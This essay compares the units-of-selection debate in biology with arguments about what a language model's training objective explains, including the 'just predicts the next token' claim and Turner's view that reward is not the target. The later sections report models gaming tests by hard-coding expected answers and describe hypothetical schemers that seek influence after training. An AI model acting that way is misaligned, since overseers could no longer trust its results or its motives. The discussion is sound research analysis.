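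The main reply is that evolutionary theory predicts what would happen if someone changed the population, which a mere summary could not do. Krupp, who calls attempts to remove causes from the theory "misguided", attributes its power to predict and explain to its causal assumptions. Okasha and Otsuka contrast two equations. The Price equation always matches the observed change exactly, but nobody can work out its terms for a generation until that generation has reproduced. The equation that animal and plant breeders use multiplies the strength of selection by the heritability of the trait. It almost never matches the result exactly, but breeders can use it to predict the result before they choose what to breed. It works because the causes connecting parents, offspring and fitness stay roughly the same.

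A statisticalist can answer that prediction doesn't require causation, since a barometer predicts storms without causing them. The stronger version of the reply therefore relies on intervention. If doctors made the chances of survival equal for all three sickle-cell genotypes, selection would stop changing the frequency of the sickle allele, which in a large population would stay at about the value it had reached. Defenders of the causal view take this to show that differences in fitness cause evolutionary change.

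Matthen and Ariew can accept that the treatment would work and say that it does so by changing what happens to individual people, with the population's response being the sum of those changes. Here too, the two sides are arguing about a whole and its parts, and no experiment can change the differences in survival across a population while leaving every individual's chances the same. Statisticalism is therefore hard to refute by intervention alone, but it also does not settle much of the dispute about alleles, because it concerns fitness as a statistic of populations. Replacing one sickle allele in one fertilised egg changes that egg's chance of survival, and a statisticalist has no reason to deny that the replacement is a cause.

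## What a training objective does, and how many ways it can be described

The dispute about alleles has a counterpart in machine learning. People often explain an AI model's behaviour by its training objective, the quantity that training lowers or raises. Whether this explanation is causal depends on what happens during training, and an engineer can follow training far more closely than a biologist can follow selection in a herd of deer.

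### One step of next-token training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. In the first stage of training, a program runs the model on existing text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that follows. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this stage in detail.

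Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the only three possible tokens, and the second is correct. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, −log 0.2. This is 1.61 nats with natural logarithms, or 2.32 bits with base-2 logarithms. If the model had given the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11 nats.

The network computes its probabilities from three scores, one for each token, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes as each score rises. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives each entry as the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. Here the entries are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry, so the second score rises and the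 other two fall.

If the program could change the scores directly, with a *learning rate* (a multiplier for the step size) of 0.5, the probabilities would become about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.11, and the loss would fall from 1.61 to 1.09 nats. The third token would become slightly more probable even though its score fell, because the first token's score would fall much further.

The program can change only the weights, so it must compute how each weight affects the loss through the scores. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of the same textbook, works through one training step for a tiny model that classifies reviews as positive or negative by counting words. A positive review contains three positive words and two negative ones. The weights for both kinds of word start at zero, so the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 when the correct value is 1. Multiplying the error of −0.5 by the word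 counts gives gradients of −1.5 and −1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise to 0.15 and 0.10.

The weight for negative words rises because raising it would help on this one review. Other reviews, in which negative words accompany a negative verdict, will lower it again, so programs often average the gradients over a batch of several hundred examples before changing the weights.

### Steps based on a reward

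In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answer and receives a score, the *reward*. The basic update in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by its *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected.

The same numbers can describe three complete answers instead of three tokens, with only the second answer earning a reward of 1. In the simplest version, the multiplier is the reward itself. When the model produces the second answer, its scores change in proportion to −0.7, 0.8 and −0.1, as in the next-token step. The other two answers leave the scores unchanged because their reward is zero. The model produces the second answer one time in five, so the average change is proportional to −0.14, 0.16 and −0.02.

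*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the likeness in the other direction and rewrites the gradient of supervised training as a *policy gradient*, the usual name for this kind of reward-based step. The algebra is sound, though the paper notes that it stretches the term slightly. But this description leaves out where the text comes from. Supervised training uses a fixed collection of text, while in reinforcement learning the model generates the answers that are rewarded, so an excellent answer that it almost never produces will almost never be reinforced.

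Current models are trained in several stages with different objectives. Jurafsky and Martin list three. Pretraining uses next-token loss on enormous amounts of text, instruction tuning uses the same loss on instructions paired with correct responses, and preference alignment uses people's choices between two responses. Heintz's (2026) Linköping University lecture *Fine-tuning and Alignment* adds reinforcement learning on tasks where strong rewards are available, such as coding. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* also puts rewards for verifiable tasks after preference tuning.

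Each training stage starts from the weights left by the previous one. Such a model therefore has more than one training objective, and anyone who uses "the training objective" to explain a behaviour should specify the stage.

### Three descriptions of every update

Even a single stage has several correct descriptions. Suppose a text consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25 in turn. The probability of the whole text is their product, 0.025. The losses are 1, 2.32 and 2 bits, and their sum, 5.32, equals −log₂ 0.025. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, lowering the total loss is the same as raising the probability of the text, which statisticians call *maximising likelihood*.

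Engineers more often describe training as minimising *cross-entropy*. This is the average of −log(model's probability) over the tokens that might come next, weighted by their correct probabilities. In training, the token that comes next in the text is given a correct probability of 1 and all others 0, so only that token's term remains, and it equals the loss from the worked example.

The loss is also the length of a code. *Arithmetic coding* compresses texts by giving short codes to probable ones and long codes to improbable ones. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states that the code for a text needs to be at most 2 bits longer than the model's total loss on it. The three-token text therefore needs at most 7 bits, and for a whole book the extra 2 bits are negligible. The paper also builds a model from a compressor, and the model's loss on each text is no greater than the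 length of the compressor's code for it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that current language models are trained with "a maximum-compression objective".

These three descriptions give the same updates, with two small qualifications. A loss and its gradient are 1.44 times as large in bits as in nats, so the engineer has to divide the learning rate by 1.44 to get the same step. The code length also has to be the ideal one, 5.32 bits, because an actual code has a whole number of bits, and a length that changes in jumps gives no useful gradient.

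"Shortening a code" is more than a figure of speech for training, even though a training program need not compress any files. The same calculation fixes both the ideal code length and the likelihood, so an engineer cannot change one while holding the other fixed. No experiment could show that training works by raising likelihood and not by shortening the code. A genotype's fitness and the contextual fitnesses of its alleles are similarly related under equal transmission, where the disagreement was about how to divide up one set of facts.

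### Equivalences that preserve less

Other equivalences hold only on average. In reinforcement learning, engineers often subtract a *baseline* from the reward, usually to make the updates less erratic. The average reward in the three-answer example is 0.2. Subtracting it means that the second answer counts as 0.8 and the others as −0.2:

| Answer produced | Chance | Change in the three scores, plain reward | Change with a baseline of 0.2 |
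|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.06, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.70, 0.80, −0.10 | −0.56, 0.64, −0.08 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.14, 0.04, −0.18 |
| Average | | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 |

Each of the three possible updates differs between the two columns, but the average update is the same. The averages match because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero when weighted by the model's own probabilities, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. This holds for one step from the same weights. After that step the two models usually differ, so they may produce different answers and drift further apart.

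Two training objectives can also be equivalent in a weaker sense, by having the same best solution. Suppose a robot gets a reward for reaching a door at the end of a corridor. It may wander for a long time before earning anything, so an engineer adds 1 point for each step towards the door and subtracts 1 for each step away. The total bonus then depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so pacing back and forth earns nothing extra. If the engineer forgot the penalty for stepping away, the robot could collect points forever without going through the door.

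Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding rewards of the first kind never changes which behaviour is best. They call this *potential-based shaping*, because each bonus is a difference between the values, or potentials, of two states. Apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by working out the full set of changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour the same.

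Robots can still learn at very different speeds under the two rewards, and a robot whose training stops early may behave differently under each. But sometimes the difference amounts to a different starting point. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers learners that keep a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action. A learner without the bonuses makes the same updates as one with them if the potentials are built into its initial estimates. An engineer can thus put the same guidance in either the reward or the initial estimates, so "the reward taught it to approach the door" may be true of only one of two robots that learned in step.

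Preference training provides a harder case to classify. Engineers often subtract a penalty based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the model close to the one it started as. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Let π₀(x) be the starting probability of answer x, r(x) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The updated belief, or *posterior*, is

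π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the three answers would go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07. With β = 0.5, they would go to about 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. Without any penalty, the best solution would be to give the second answer every time, which Korbak and colleagues call *distribution collapse*.

Two claims are easy to run together here. One is that training reduces the model's divergence from this posterior. For a model with probabilities π,

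average reward − β KL(π, π₀) = −β KL(π, π*) + β log Z.

The last term does not depend on the model's weights, so the two sides have the same exact gradient throughout training. The other claim, that the trained model is the Bayesian posterior, holds only at the best solution, and only if the network can represent the posterior. Halfway through training, the model's probabilities are neither the prior nor the posterior.

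Engineers may also leave out the penalty and stop training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result covers this practice, and suggests that such results are only a rough guide to practice anyway. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why, in one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

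They nevertheless think that the Bayesian description is better and that calling the procedure reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that reduce a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. This is good evidence that the penalty matters, but it doesn't favour either description of the procedure with the penalty, because the penalty can equally well count as part of the reward. The Bayesian description does cover more of the related methods, which is the kind of advantage Sterelny and Kitcher claimed for the gene's point of view.

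### How a loss differs from an allele's fitness

A batch of training examples can produce the same kind of misleading average as a population of genotypes. Suppose a batch contains many sentences that begin "The professor said that", half of which continue with "he" and half with "she", and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The gradient on the score for "he" is −0.5 in the "he" sentences and 0.5 in the "she" sentences. The average is zero, although each sentence alone would raise or lower the score. Similarly, the alleles at the sickle-cell equilibrium have equal average fitnesses while selection on the genotypes continues.

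The training program computes an average gradient and uses it to update the weights, whereas only a theorist computes an allele's average fitness. If an engineer altered the average gradient in the computer's memory before the update, the weights would change accordingly, whatever the individual training sentences contained. In a population, people live or die, and nothing adds up the results and adjusts the allele frequencies to match.

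An engineer can also change the loss while keeping the data, network and starting weights the same. Suppose 60 per cent of the sentences continue with "he" and 40 per cent with "she". A model that fully minimises −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct word, will give the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the engineer replaces −log p with 1 − p, the best solution is to give "he" a probability of 1. The choice of loss therefore passes the interventionist test, which average allelic fitness largely fails.

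However, this is true of the formula from which the program derives its gradients, not of the loss value that engineers watch during training. *Logistic Regression* marks computing the loss as an optional step for reporting, because the program can calculate the gradient without it. Deleting the line that prints the loss would not change any of the weights. The loss curve is therefore a record in the sense that Gould meant by bookkeeping.

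Gradient training also works on one model, while selection sorts a population. Wolves can make a herd faster only if it already contains both slow and fast deer, but a training program calculates which small changes to the model would reduce the loss and makes them. In plain gradient training, a weight that has no effect on the loss doesn't change, whereas a useless allele can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

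A model's behaviours can still hitchhike in a similar way. Many behaviours depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one may alter another that the loss never measured. Sober's distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it is therefore useful here, although no selection among models has taken place.

The contrast with selection does not hold for all machine learning. *Evolution strategies* try many slightly different settings of the weights, rank them by performance, and move towards the better ones. Engineers may also train several models and keep the best.

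### Frank's common equation

The biologist Steven Frank has nevertheless put both processes into one equation. In *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (Frank 2025), he starts from Price's division of evolutionary change and derives

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ stands for the traits of a population or the weights of a model, and Δθ is the change in them. The *force* f is the slope of fitness or performance with respect to θ. The *metric* M determines how far a given force moves θ in each direction. The *bias* b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

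The eight deer in two herds show how this works for selection. Half the deer are fast (1) and half are slow (0), so their speed has a variance of 0.25. The relative fitness of fast deer is 1 higher than that of slow deer. Multiplying the variance by this difference gives 0.25, the increase already found in the proportion of fast deer. In plain gradient training, as Frank notes, the force is the gradient of performance and the metric is the learning rate.

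The two metrics have the same place in the equation but different origins. The deer's variance comes from the herds. If every deer were equally slow, the variance would be zero and selection could not make them faster, however useful speed was. An engineer chooses the learning rate, and training changes a single model even though there is no variation to select from.

Frank writes that the equation is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that, before anyone applies it, it is "simply a notational partition of change". He also distinguishes two ways of using fitness. The Price equation defines a type's fitness from the change itself, as its new frequency divided by its old one. Most learning algorithms instead begin with a performance function and calculate the change from it. A biologist who knows the survival rates in advance can do the same, and Frank then calls fitness "an identified driving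 force". The symbol and the arithmetic are the same in both uses, so one cannot tell from the equation whether a given fitness is a record of the change or a cause of it.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) draws a similar parallel, matching an organism's genotype to a network's weights and its phenotype to the states of the network's neurons. The paper derives this parallel by assuming a general principle about entropy, which is not evidence for or against cells and computers changing by similar means.

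Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, objects that Frank's law is "taxonomic rather than generative". In *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer 2026), he argues that the law can divide an algorithm into force, metric, bias and noise without identifying a mode of reproduction or pattern of deaths that would produce the same steps. He instead starts with an asexual population that mutates and reproduces, and asks which training algorithms could simulate part of it. Ordinary gradient training can do this if it includes noise of a particular size, which depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's variance is changing. Adam, a widely used algorithm that adds momentum and adjusts the step for each weight, can do it only after Grimmer alters its momentum term.

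Adam fits Frank's equation as it stands, so fitting the equation is not enough to make something a simulation of evolution, let alone a case of it. Different procedures can also produce the same pattern of change. Grimmer discusses a procedure from Whitelam and colleagues (2021) that randomly mutates a network's weights and accepts or rejects each mutation by a rule borrowed from physics. It approximates gradient descent with noise, although it tests random changes instead of calculating a slope. Wilson's complaint about biologists who infer a common process from common mathematics applies here too.

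The shared mathematics is still useful because it suggests where a result from one field might carry over to the other. For instance, when mutation rates are high, selection can favour genotypes that tolerate mutation over fitter but more fragile ones. Grimmer credits Kucharavy and colleagues with relating this to neural networks that settle where small changes in the weights do little harm. Researchers have to examine both cases to find out whether they have similar causes.

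### Two questions about an objective

Suppose engineers train a robot arm with a reward for every round marble it picks up, and all the round marbles in training are red, as in Sober's toy. To find out whether the objective caused the weights, the engineers could train an identical arm with a reward for square marbles. If its weights differ and it picks up square marbles, the reward made a difference, along with the marbles, the network and the starting weights.

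The objective may not describe what the weights now do. The arm may have learned to pick up red things instead of round ones. Offering it a round green marble and a square red one would settle this, but training it again would not. If it takes the red one, "it picks up round marbles" is the wrong description of the arm, even though the reward for roundness caused its weights. The program that gave the reward may no longer be running by then, and changing its formula would not affect an arm whose weights are fixed.

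The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. A model that learns chess only by predicting strong players' moves never receives a reward for winning, but we may predict its moves very well by assuming that it plays to win. If someone copied its weights into a new machine, the copy would play the same chess without having been trained.

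## The claim that a language model only predicts the next token

A training objective can shape a model's weights without describing what the model does with them. People often overlook this when they argue that a chatbot only predicts the next token. They point out that engineers trained the model to predict the next token of a text and that it writes its answers one token at a time. Many then infer that the model cannot reason or understand, and some that it cannot be dangerous.

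Both premises are roughly true. But "it predicts the next token" can describe how engineers trained a model, the form of its output, or the processes inside it. The premises support the first two readings, while the conclusion depends on the third.

### Training, output and internal processes

As a description of training, the claim is true of pretraining but leaves out the later stages. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper (2026) describes asking GPT-2, an old model with only pretraining, who was president in 1880. GPT-2 treated the question as if it came from the middle of a history book and continued the text with invented details about a president who resigned. Current chatbots usually answer such questions because they were further trained to follow instructions. Piper concludes that they are not simply next-token predictors. The comparison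 is a little unfair, since GPT-2 is also a very weak model, as Piper admits.

A reader objected below the essay that further training only shifts the model's predictions, so every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. This is correct about the form of the output, since a program picks one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. But "prediction" is an odd word for this after reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model's prediction can be checked against the actual next token. When a chatbot answers a new question, there is no existing answer to predict, and reinforcement learning has made high-scoring answers more probable whether or not anyone would have written them.

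Producing text one token at a time also restricts very little what a model can output. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that generating a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating it whole, since any distribution over texts can be split into next-token steps. Tokens can also be commands to other programs. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

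A model's output also does not reveal its training objective. In *multi-token prediction*, engineers train a model to predict several future tokens at once, but the model still writes one token at a time. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that ordinary training encourages shortcuts and uses this method for that reason.

Neither premise establishes what happens inside the model. A program that prints the digits of π could be calculating them or reading them from a file. Similarly, a language model might complete a sum by recalling similar sums or by adding the digits and carrying. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the machinery that runs the algorithm. "Predict the next token" describes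 the problem but not the algorithm. The paper warns that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and machinery, but this does not make it any easier to infer the algorithm from the problem.

The word "only" needs separate evidence. *Against LLM Reductionism* observes that calling a model "just" autocomplete suggests that it memorises by rote and cannot cope with unfamiliar data. Finding out whether either is true of a particular model requires testing it.

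### The comparison with the gene's-eye view

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber 2024) connects this argument to the dispute about genes. Its main example of an opponent is Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who said that, as a matter of engineering, a language model simply predicts the next token. Shanahan also thought next-token prediction was enough for models to solve reasoning problems they had not seen before, so he was not belittling them.

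Grzankowski and colleagues begin with a problem for anyone who wants to reduce a language model to its simplest operations. The model multiplies large arrays of numbers, so the same reduction would make it just a number cruncher. They answer that prediction is the model's function because engineers adjusted the arithmetic to make it better at predicting tokens. But engineers later adjusted the same weights to make the model better at answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning these are its functions too.

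Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 is a fluid for displacing water from machine parts. They deny that it is also a lubricant, because although many people use it as one, the company has apparently not reformulated it for that purpose. They think language models are like Play-Doh because developers have refined them for new uses.

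This is a reasonable account of what a product is for, but it makes the answer depend on how the model was trained. Suppose two laboratories arrived at identical weights, one by pretraining alone and the other by training on advice as well. Only the second model would count as an adviser, although both would give the same advice. Someone could also accept the argument and still say that the model "just" produces whatever its trainers approve of, which is close to a description that Piper considers far more accurate than next-token prediction.

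Their other argument, about explanation, compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The baseball model knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is not much help with whisking an egg. Since both models predict tokens, token prediction does not explain the difference. A JNPer can easily reply that one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking. The example shows that an explanation has to mention the training data, but not that it has to mention anything above the level of tokens.

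The comparison with biology is meant to supply the missing step. Grzankowski and colleagues take the gene's-eye view to be that genes are the only units of selection, and they think it loses explanations of two kinds:

- **Evolution.** A biologist who considers only competition between selfish genetic elements will miss the selection on the whole genome that keeps its parts working together.
- **Development.** An organism's growth depends on resources from its environment and on the spatial arrangement of its parts, as well as on DNA. Its genes alone do not explain how it takes shape.

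Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that biologists and JNPers both wrongly think that explaining how something is assembled explains everything about it. A model assembles a paragraph token by token, but the finished paragraph also has a structure. Its sentences are grammatical, its pronouns refer to the right people, and together the sentences answer a question. Grzankowski and colleagues think JNPers cannot explain how a model learns to produce this structure. They point to *attention heads*, the parts of the network that bring in information from many earlier tokens, as a sign that the model has learned a network of associations between tokens. They conclude that a language model is both a next-token predictor and a "token network mapping" device.

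They add a formal comparison with reinforcement learning. Suppose a learner has two responses, each with a weight of 1, and chooses between them in proportion to their weights. Only one response succeeds, and each success adds 1 to its weight. After eight successes its weight is 9, and the learner chooses it nine times in ten. If the weights instead stand for the numbers of two types of organism, the same arithmetic describes the successful type spreading through a population.

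### Where the comparison fails

The criticism of the gene's-eye view applies mainly to its monist form. A pluralist can count the rest of the genome as part of a gene's environment, as Waters did for the t-allele in mice, without losing any facts about selection on the genome. Selfish genetic elements are also a strange choice of example, because they are the cases that gene-level descriptions handle best. The point about development is correct, but Dawkins's "gene for reading" only had to make a difference to reading, not explain how a child grows a brain.

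Tokens are also poor counterparts for genes. Genes help build the bodies on whose survival their own copying depends, whereas tokens are a model's output. The weights are a closer match because training changes and preserves them, and a sentence is more like a piece of behaviour. In pretraining, the sentences a model might write have no effect on its weights. The comparison between tokens and genes works better for reinforcement learning, where one score for a whole answer can change the probability of every token in it, much as one body's survival affects all the genes inside it.

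Pretraining does not fit the formal comparison well either, because the program computes an update from the correct token without the model having to choose it first. Someone who says that a language model only predicts the next token can also accept that it has attention heads, because "next token" describes what the model predicts and doesn't limit how much of the earlier text it can use. A good predictor will use a great deal of it.

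The main point holds despite these faults, but it depends little on biology. A correct account of how a model assembles a paragraph may not explain why the paragraph makes sense.

### Alexander on levels of optimisation

Scott Alexander (2026) wrote *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* in response to commenters who accepted Piper's point about later training but still thought the model ran on next-token prediction underneath. He thinks they confuse the process that shaped a system with the processes inside it.

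He compares language models with the human brain. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a genome cannot contain a person's native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to *predictive coding*, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by predicting what the senses will register next and correcting itself when it is wrong. Knowing that tigers pounce helps to predict a tiger's movements, so the brain acquires knowledge of tigers by learning to predict. But a person doing a sum is thinking about arithmetic, not about reproduction or the next sensation.

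In an AI model, the company corresponds to evolution and next-token training corresponds to predictive learning. The mechanisms this training produces inside the model need not resemble guesses about tokens. Alexander cites research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. Claude represents the relevant quantities as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, a method nobody could have worked out from the training objective.

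Alexander also offers a simpler analogy, comparing the claim that an AI is just a next-token predictor to the claim that people are just survival-and-reproduction machines. He admits that this is "slightly off" because it matches next-token training with evolution instead of with learning in the brain. The flaw matters little, because the uncontroversial fact that selection for reproduction produced creatures who can do arithmetic is enough to refute the inference from "X shaped it" to "X is all it does". The corrected version depends on predictive coding, a theory about the brain that, as Alexander says, does not exactly match next-token training.

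He goes too far in claiming that people are predictors at every level where AI models are. A pretrained model's output is its prediction, but a person's speech is not a prediction of their next sensation. The analogy also gives no positive evidence that a model reasons, since evolution also shaped barnacles, which don't do arithmetic.

### Turner on reward and goals

People make a similar inference about reinforcement learning, that because engineers train an AI with rewards, a sufficiently capable AI will want reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this does not follow. Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

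Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press updates the robot's network to strengthen whatever led to the rubbish going in, such as a tendency to grab things that look like rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to try to press the button itself, since its training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people by suggesting pleasure, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. A loss also changes a network without automatically becoming its goal.

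One objection is that training favours models that get a lot of reward, and so favours models that want it. Turner replies that evolution favoured genetic fitness but did not produce people who care most about it. Training also favours whatever reliably accompanies reward just as strongly. The robot arm, for example, may have learned to pick up red things instead of round ones. We therefore can't infer a desire for reward from training on reward, but such a desire could still develop.

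Turner has revised the essay several times. A correction in November 2022 removed the claim that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it. A note in September 2023 limited the argument to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without learning to simulate the environment. The essay had already allowed for other cases. In *value iteration*, a program repeatedly updates its estimate of the future reward available from each situation, and under suitable conditions its choices come to maximise reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Part of the disagreement is over the word "target". A training algorithm may adjust weights to increase reward even if the trained model doesn't use reward to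 choose its actions. But a system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does choose by reward, so Turner was right to narrow the claim.

By 2025, language models were often caught cheating on tasks, for example by writing code that contained the expected answers to its tests. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner replied that this was *specification gaming*, or finding an unintended way to satisfy the stated task, and did not show a desire for reward itself. Turner did withdraw one argument from the 2022 essay, which had assumed that a system would acquire other goals before it knew anything about reward. A language model has already read about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner now considers reward optimizers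 more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce them spontaneously.

One commenter agreed that pure reward optimizers had not appeared, but thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 did, in a weak sense, want to "solve the task" and would tamper with tests to do so. They added that "the task" is closer to the reward than to what people intended. If so, the difference between wanting reward and wanting something close to it may not matter much for safety.

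*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) takes a position between these views. It treats a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions, and holds that a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. In a simplified case, three kinds of motivation could earn equally high reward:

- A reward-seeker does what is rewarded because it wants the reward, or something closely tied to being selected.
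- A *schemer* does the same things because it wants influence after training, which it can use for some other goal.
- A "kludge" has many narrower motivations, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the grader elsewhere, which together produce the rewarded behaviour.

Which of these motivations a model will have depends not only on training rewards but also on what it learned in pretraining, which motivations are simpler for a network to represent, and how much reasoning each requires. The training objective still works against motivations that lead to poorly rewarded behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides the first kind further. For example, a model might want a high reward, or it might want to be chosen for deployment even if that meant getting less reward. Developers could tell these apart by openly offering a high reward for bad behaviour. A model that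 wanted reward would accept, while one that wanted deployment would refuse in order to keep its chances of being deployed.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later piece by the model's author, says that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when the AI reflects on them. A person can reconsider a habit without being rewarded for it, and an AI that deliberates at length might do something similar.

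### What the objective does explain

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) is the strongest recent defence of the deflationary view. It describes text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry learned probabilities. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so the paper treats *hallucinations*, fluent statements with no basis in fact, as an expected result rather than a malfunction. In this view, larger models have better probabilities but do the same kind of computation.

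They are right that the pretraining loss does not distinguish truth from falsehood. If a myth appears in most texts on a subject, a model lowers its loss by learning to repeat it. But the random walk describes only the model's output. We could also describe a calculator that prints its answer digit by digit as walking on a graph of digits, and this would not show that it cannot add. The model computes the probabilities at each step from the whole preceding text, and the dispute is about what that computation involves. Later training can also reward correctness, as it does in coding.

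Other work derives specific consequences from the objective. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* proves that a model obtained by minimising next-token loss will generate text indistinguishable from its training text. The proof turns any test that could tell the two apart into a way of lowering the loss. Suppose the model's stories change a character's name halfway through more often than real stories do. An engineer could use a test for this flaw to make wrong names less probable, which would lower the next-token loss. Once such corrections can no longer lower the loss, the flaw must be gone. This explains how an objective that scores one token at a time can produce coherence over long passages, which is a good reason not to dismiss explanations that appeal to the objective as empty.

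The training objective can also explain failures. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) discusses models that contradict themselves across related questions. A model might put the chance of rain at 70 per cent when asked whether it will rain, and the chance of dry weather at 50 per cent when asked whether it will stay dry. A gambler could then sell it a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and a 50-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and the model would lose 20 cents whatever happens. According to the paper's "objective-defect theorem", no amount of data or scale removes this kind of defect, and engineers must add to the objective a term that compares answers across contexts.

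*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* describes another possible failure. During ordinary training, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. A model trained on routes may therefore learn to continue from the last correct step without learning to plan the whole route. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) raises the concern that next-token training rewards exact wording over meaning. It reports that models trained instead to predict *concepts*, groups of words that are interchangeable in context, handle unfamiliar kinds of text better.

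These explanations all compare one training objective with another, so an engineer can check them by changing the objective and retraining. For example, training on single tokens rather than concepts may explain why one model depends more on wording than another. "It only predicts the next token" makes no such comparison, and it was equally true of ordinary models that failed at arithmetic and of later ones that succeeded.

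### When a second explanation is redundant

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for an explanation by training or mechanism to make an explanation by reasoning or belief unnecessary: the two must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the explanation by training or mechanism must be better. Neuroscientists can explain a person's behaviour by the activity of neurons, but most people do not conclude that the person's beliefs had nothing to do with it. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a language model has to explain why neural activity doesn't rule them out in people.

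Predicting the next token is often not an alternative to a task such as logical reasoning, because the prediction includes that task. Predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem as well as a prediction problem. A model might solve this famous example from memory, but nothing in the training objective prevents it from learning to draw such conclusions in general. Grzankowski and colleagues also object that "it predicts the next token" fits any output after the fact and doesn't predict which outputs to expect.

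They accept that the two explanations sometimes compete. If a model outputs "I am in pain", its training on people's descriptions of pain plausibly explains the output completely, and the output is then poor evidence that the model feels anything. So the deflationary argument has to be judged separately for each ability. It is much stronger against a model's reports of its feelings than against its arithmetic, because one can check a sum without trusting the model's reports about itself.

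In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's work on genes, an allele's contextual fitnesses keep all the information in the genotype model, while its average fitness discards some. Likewise, a complete list of a model's next-token probabilities, for every possible preceding text, would fully describe the model's outputs, including how likely it was to give any answer to any question. The bare statement that the model predicts tokens contains almost none of that information.

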